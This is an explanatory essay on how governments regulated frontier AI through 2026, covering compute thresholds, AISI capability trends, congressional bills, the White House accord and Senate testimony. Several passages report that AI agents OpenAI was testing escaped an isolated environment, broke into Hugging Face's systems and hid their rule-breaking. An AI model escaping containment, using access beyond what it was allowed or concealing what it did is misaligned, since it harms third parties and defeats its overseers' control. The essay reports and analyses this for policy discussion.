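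Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model meets this test once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, as Llama 3.1's did. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so this duty can begin before the model exists. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025.

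California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Developers who exceed it must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarize for the state the risks from using their models internally.

Neither threshold measures danger. Lawmakers chose compute because models trained with more of it have usually been more capable, and because a developer can count it before testing anything. It becomes a worse guide as training methods improve. If a given capability takes C0 operations today and that requirement halves every h months, then after t months it takes

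C0 × 2^(−t/h)

Using language models released up to 2023, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to train a model to a given capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, it has halved three and a half times in the 28 months between August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force, and December 2026. A capability that took 10^25 operations then, the Act's threshold, would now take about 9 × 10^23, less than a tenth of the threshold, and a developer could build it without notifying anyone. Epoch AI's margin of error for the halving time, five to 14 months, puts the figure anywhere between a fiftieth and a quarter of the threshold. The threshold also doesn't count the computing power a model uses while answering.

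A fixed compute threshold also becomes too broad over time. The leading companies stay above it because they use their efficiency gains to build better models and keep increasing their compute, but more and more of their followers cross it with models that are no longer remarkable. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, or keep raising it to cover only the few models whose abilities nobody has seen before.

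Both laws allow for revision. The Commission can change its threshold and add individual models that fall below it, and a California agency has to recommend updates every year from 2027. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, partly because small specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones. SB 53 still relies on compute, but it mostly requires disclosure, so covering the wrong model causes some unnecessary paperwork and little other harm.

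### The doubling times British ministers use

The United Kingdom's government tests AI models itself through the AI Security Institute (AISI), which it set up in 2023. The country has no compute threshold in law. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the doubling time for the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete at no more than about eight months. It also found that the best models completed over 40% of hour-long software tasks by mid-2025, up from less than 5% in late 2023. The government published these results in December 2025 to cut through hype and misinformation, according to AISI's *Frontier AI trends report factsheet* (2025). AISI warned readers not to treat the results as a forecast.

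The estimated doubling time soon fell from eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which the trade press covered in May 2026, reports that by February the institute had estimated 4.7 months, for tasks at 80% success since late 2024. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Part of the drop probably comes from the later start date, since the December chart goes back to early 2023. METR's doubling time fell for the same reason.

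Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend. AISI couldn't tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a still faster trend, because its set had only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos solved all six every time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) also reports AISI's caution that no single benchmark result precisely measures capability.

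Two British ministers had already acted on the trend. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders on 15 April, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote that AISI believed "frontier model capabilities" were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. AISI's published figures cover only the length of cybersecurity tasks in its own tests. The ministers also appear to have rounded its estimate of 4.7 months down to four, though they may have had a newer estimate that included Mythos. The difference matters because task length grows 5.9-fold in a year at 4.7 months per doubling and eightfold at four, compared with 2.8-fold at eight.

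The loose wording did little harm, because the letter asked for precautions that make sense at any doubling time. It asked boards to discuss cyber risk, and companies to get a basic security certificate and sign up for free government warnings. Demanding that companies replace their software within a year would have needed much better evidence. In AISI's most realistic tests, models attacked small, undefended networks, so the results can't show how often attacks on real companies will succeed.

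In October, the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that officials were working out how to respond to a serious incident involving AI agents, systems that act on their own. Such an incident could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Officials would also look at how organisations could report near misses. These reports could ease the evidence dilemma described earlier, since officials would learn about failures before one did serious damage.

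### Congress heard about the trend first

American lawmakers discussed advanced AI before the incidents of 2026. At a House hearing in June 2025, members asked about superintelligence and about AI doing AI research, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said he was working on a bill to stop developers from releasing AI until they knew it was safe.

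That September the economist Samuel Hammond described METR's findings to another House subcommittee. In the passage quoted in EIN Presswire's *Hearing Wrap Up*, he gave a doubling time of four to seven months and said agents were two doublings, or eight to 14 months, from doing tasks that take a person an eight-hour day. He didn't mention there that METR's findings were based on a 50% success rate. At that rate, Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours within five months, sooner than he had forecast.

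The subcommittee's main conclusion was that the United States must advance AI to dominate the technology race. A legislator who sees AI mainly as a contest with China may treat a short doubling time as a reason to hurry, though it can also be a reason for caution.

Next, in June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered officials to design a review of the most capable models, and leading companies accepted the design at a meeting in early August. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that developers can voluntarily give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the review covers, using tests that the government may keep classified.

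The administration didn't publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable rules, objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies doesn't work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes heavy regulation, called the framework a de facto licensing regime. Both complaints are reasonable, because outsiders can't tell whether a secret threshold is too low, too high or applied fairly.

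### From the Hugging Face break-in to Coxon's resignation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. OpenAI disclosed the break-in late that month.

On 23 July, members of both parties introduced two House bills. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* explains that under the Frontier Act, organisations licensed by the government would assess AI companies, and the commerce secretary could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems. The Frontier Act's licensing scheme would have been hard to draft in a few days, so work on it probably began before the disclosure, but supporters still used the incident to argue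 for the bills. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the office of Rep. Lieu, a sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, pointed out that a person who did what the agents did would be committing a felony.

Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic on 8 September, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He warned publicly that AI could kill everyone within a decade and, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

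The next day, Republican Anna Paulina Luna called for a special session of Congress on AI, and Democrat Ro Khanna called for a new regulator. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* quotes a policy adviser who called the warning a wake-up call and thought most politicians had never before heard directly from a researcher.

Others responded that day to the break-in itself. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that his letter drew on METR's independent assessment of the incident, published two weeks earlier. Two House members cited the incident as their reason for announcing the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents.

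On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of rival companies agreed. Trump rejected the call two days later. He wrote that no industry had ever asked for regulation that could drive it into bankruptcy, and he called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

Fifteen days after that, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent outside auditor, and set up a board committee to see that problems get fixed. The accord leaves open turning these steps into law later. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI.

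NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and doesn't settle who picks the auditors or what standards they apply. Trump called it "morally binding". In *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, Krishnan (2026) reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal replied at a hearing the next day that companies could simply stop being morally bound. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* describes the accord as an attempt to avoid new government rules, but also as the first time the administration had embraced outside evaluators, whom its officials had previously distrusted.

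### What the witnesses told the Senate

On 30 September, the subcommittee that Hawley chairs held a hearing on AI agents that escape human control. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, describes the Hugging Face incident as the hearing's central example. The witnesses used it in different ways.

In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), Painter, METR's president, said policymakers needed reliable information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems". He asked companies and the government to publish more about capabilities, safeguards and incidents.

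Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, told U.S. senators that companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) cited how much Claude could speed up the code for training a small model, which rose from threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. That is a doubling every 2.7 months, but the rate is based on two results for one task with an easily checked answer. He also cited Claude's growing share of Anthropic's research.

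Daniel Kokotajlo gave the starkest forecast, a 50% chance that AI research would be automated by the end of 2028. His five-minute statement included no data series to support the date. He instead cited the Hugging Face incident, saying that about a thousand agents had attacked the company and that companies that automated their research would have swarms hundreds of times larger. He also quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who had written that he barely looked at raw code any more.

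A senator can picture a thousand agents more easily than a doubling time. The incident showed that agents would break rules and hide it, but it isn't evidence of how soon AI will run research. That forecast is based on the measurements at Anthropic and on judgement.

Kokotajlo proposed using trends to check whether companies had slowed down after a law or agreement was in place. He wanted them to cut the share of their compute that goes to AI research from around half to, for example, 10%. If they did slow down, he said, their trend lines towards automated research would bend downwards. Inspectors could check this only if companies shared results from unreleased models with them, as Anthropic did with METR.

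METR published its report on Anthropic five weeks later. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains that the report mattered partly because information about the technology and its risks had come mainly from the companies themselves. After the report, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, proposed a committee drawn from both houses of Congress. Its *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues that the potential danger of automated AI research is urgent enough for Congress to act decisively.

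| 2026 | Step | What its backers mainly cited |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Hawley's investigation | Incident |
| 9 September | Stop Rogue AI Act announced | Incident |
| 9 September | Calls for a special session and a new regulator | Insider's warning, judging by the timing |
| 12 September | Industry leaders' call to slow down | Trend and incident |
| 23 September | Bill to ban superintelligence | Industry leaders' own warnings |
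| 29 September | White House accord | Public fear |
| 30 September | Senate testimony | Trend, incident and an insider's statement |
| November | Proposed joint select committee | Forecast danger of automated research |

### Whether governments wait for events

What happened in the autumn of 2026 partly supports the common view that governments respond to events and not to forecasts. Hammond's account of METR's trend led to no law within a year, while one break-in led to an investigation, a hearing and several bills.

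But Coxon's warning was a forecast too. Nothing had happened to the public on 8 September, and Congress had known about the break-in for six weeks. His resignation got attention because he had worked at both companies and gave up his job to speak. Lawmakers may therefore respond readily to a forecast when they trust the person making it, or when that person has given something up to make it. An approaching election also helped. According to Eastland, more than seven in ten voters in a Quinnipiac University poll preferred candidates who backed stricter AI safeguards.

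Export controls on chips are a clearer counterexample. On 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Officials cited China's military modernisation and its surveillance of its own people, both already under way. But Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had also argued that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, including advanced chips. That argument makes sense only if computing power will matter more in future, and the government acted on it without waiting for an AI disaster.

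The EU's compute threshold, SB 53, the British letter and Trump's June order also came before the break-in. So governments act on forecasts, but mostly when the measure is cheap or mainly targets a foreign rival. Testing and disclosure cost AI companies little. Chip controls reduce American firms' sales somewhat, but they burden China most. No government had made its own leading AI companies slow down because of a forecast, and by December none had done so because of the Hugging Face incident either.

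Even the lawmakers who cite the incident rely on a forecast, as Amodei did when he called for a slowdown. Hobbhahn called such incidents "warning shots", which matter only because of what may follow them.

### The case against haste

House Speaker Mike Johnson warned on 13 September that if Congress raced into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". He wanted lawmakers to meet the companies' leaders first and to handle AI as they had handled earlier technologies, without stifling innovation. Later that month, Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins and that the United States was well ahead, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Trump also opposed what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI.

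Members of both parties shared the worry about China. Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, said China would not pause if the United States did. Gary Peters, a Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place". Another Democrat, Ruben Gallego, asked why a government that tightly controls the internet would let AI agents operate freely in its economy.

Gallego's point is a good reason to expect China to control AI inside its borders, but not to expect it to slow its research. The argument about China is therefore serious against a pause by one country, but much weaker against audits, incident reports or a working off switch, which would hardly delay a model. Congress could also require these without an emergency session.

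Opponents including Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, questioned Coxon's motives by sharing posts about whether he had coordinated with nonprofits that warn of AI catastrophe. Coxon said the decision was his own. Even if he had spoken to such groups, that would reveal little about whether he was right. Cruz also called the risks "scary stuff" and said he hoped to make progress on a bipartisan bill about catastrophic threats.

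A better argument for patience is that laws written in a panic tend to be bad. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, takes this seriously but draws the opposite conclusion. After employees of AI companies published an open letter in July asking governments to build the option to "pace" AI development, the institute's assessment, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, found good evidence of rapid progress towards automated research but much less about how far this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. The institute still favoured preparing, partly because a public backlash could otherwise produce crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

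Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, turned this into a test for each proposal: it should have little downside, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research never becomes dangerous. It should also not put more careful companies and countries at a disadvantage. Their list includes giving the government a better view of AI companies' research and developing technology to verify international agreements. Someone who agrees with Johnson about haste could accept most of the list, because a prepared government is less likely to need an emergency session.

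### What was law by December 2026

Congress had passed none of the bills. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into final legislation. They also hadn't agreed whether a federal law should override state laws. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump still opposes much of what they want.

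The most sweeping bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Even some AI safety campaigners did not endorse it. The accord and the government's review of new models remained voluntary.

The EU's duties for models above its threshold and California's SB 53 were both binding and in force. New York had passed a law similar to SB 53, due to take effect in January 2027. The chip controls were also still in force. In Britain, possible additions to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill were under discussion in October, but the government had not settled their details.

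Older laws also cover AI companies. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's law against unauthorised computer access. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the Senate hearing, thought negligence and product liability laws might also apply, but expected years of confusing cases and preferred a clear new statute.

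Hawley wants AI developers to face the same liability as other manufacturers. Under a liability rule, Congress does not have to forecast AI, because each company has to judge what its models might do and pay if it judges wrongly. This works for damage a company can afford, but it gives much less protection against the kind of disaster Coxon and Kokotajlo fear, which would bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue.
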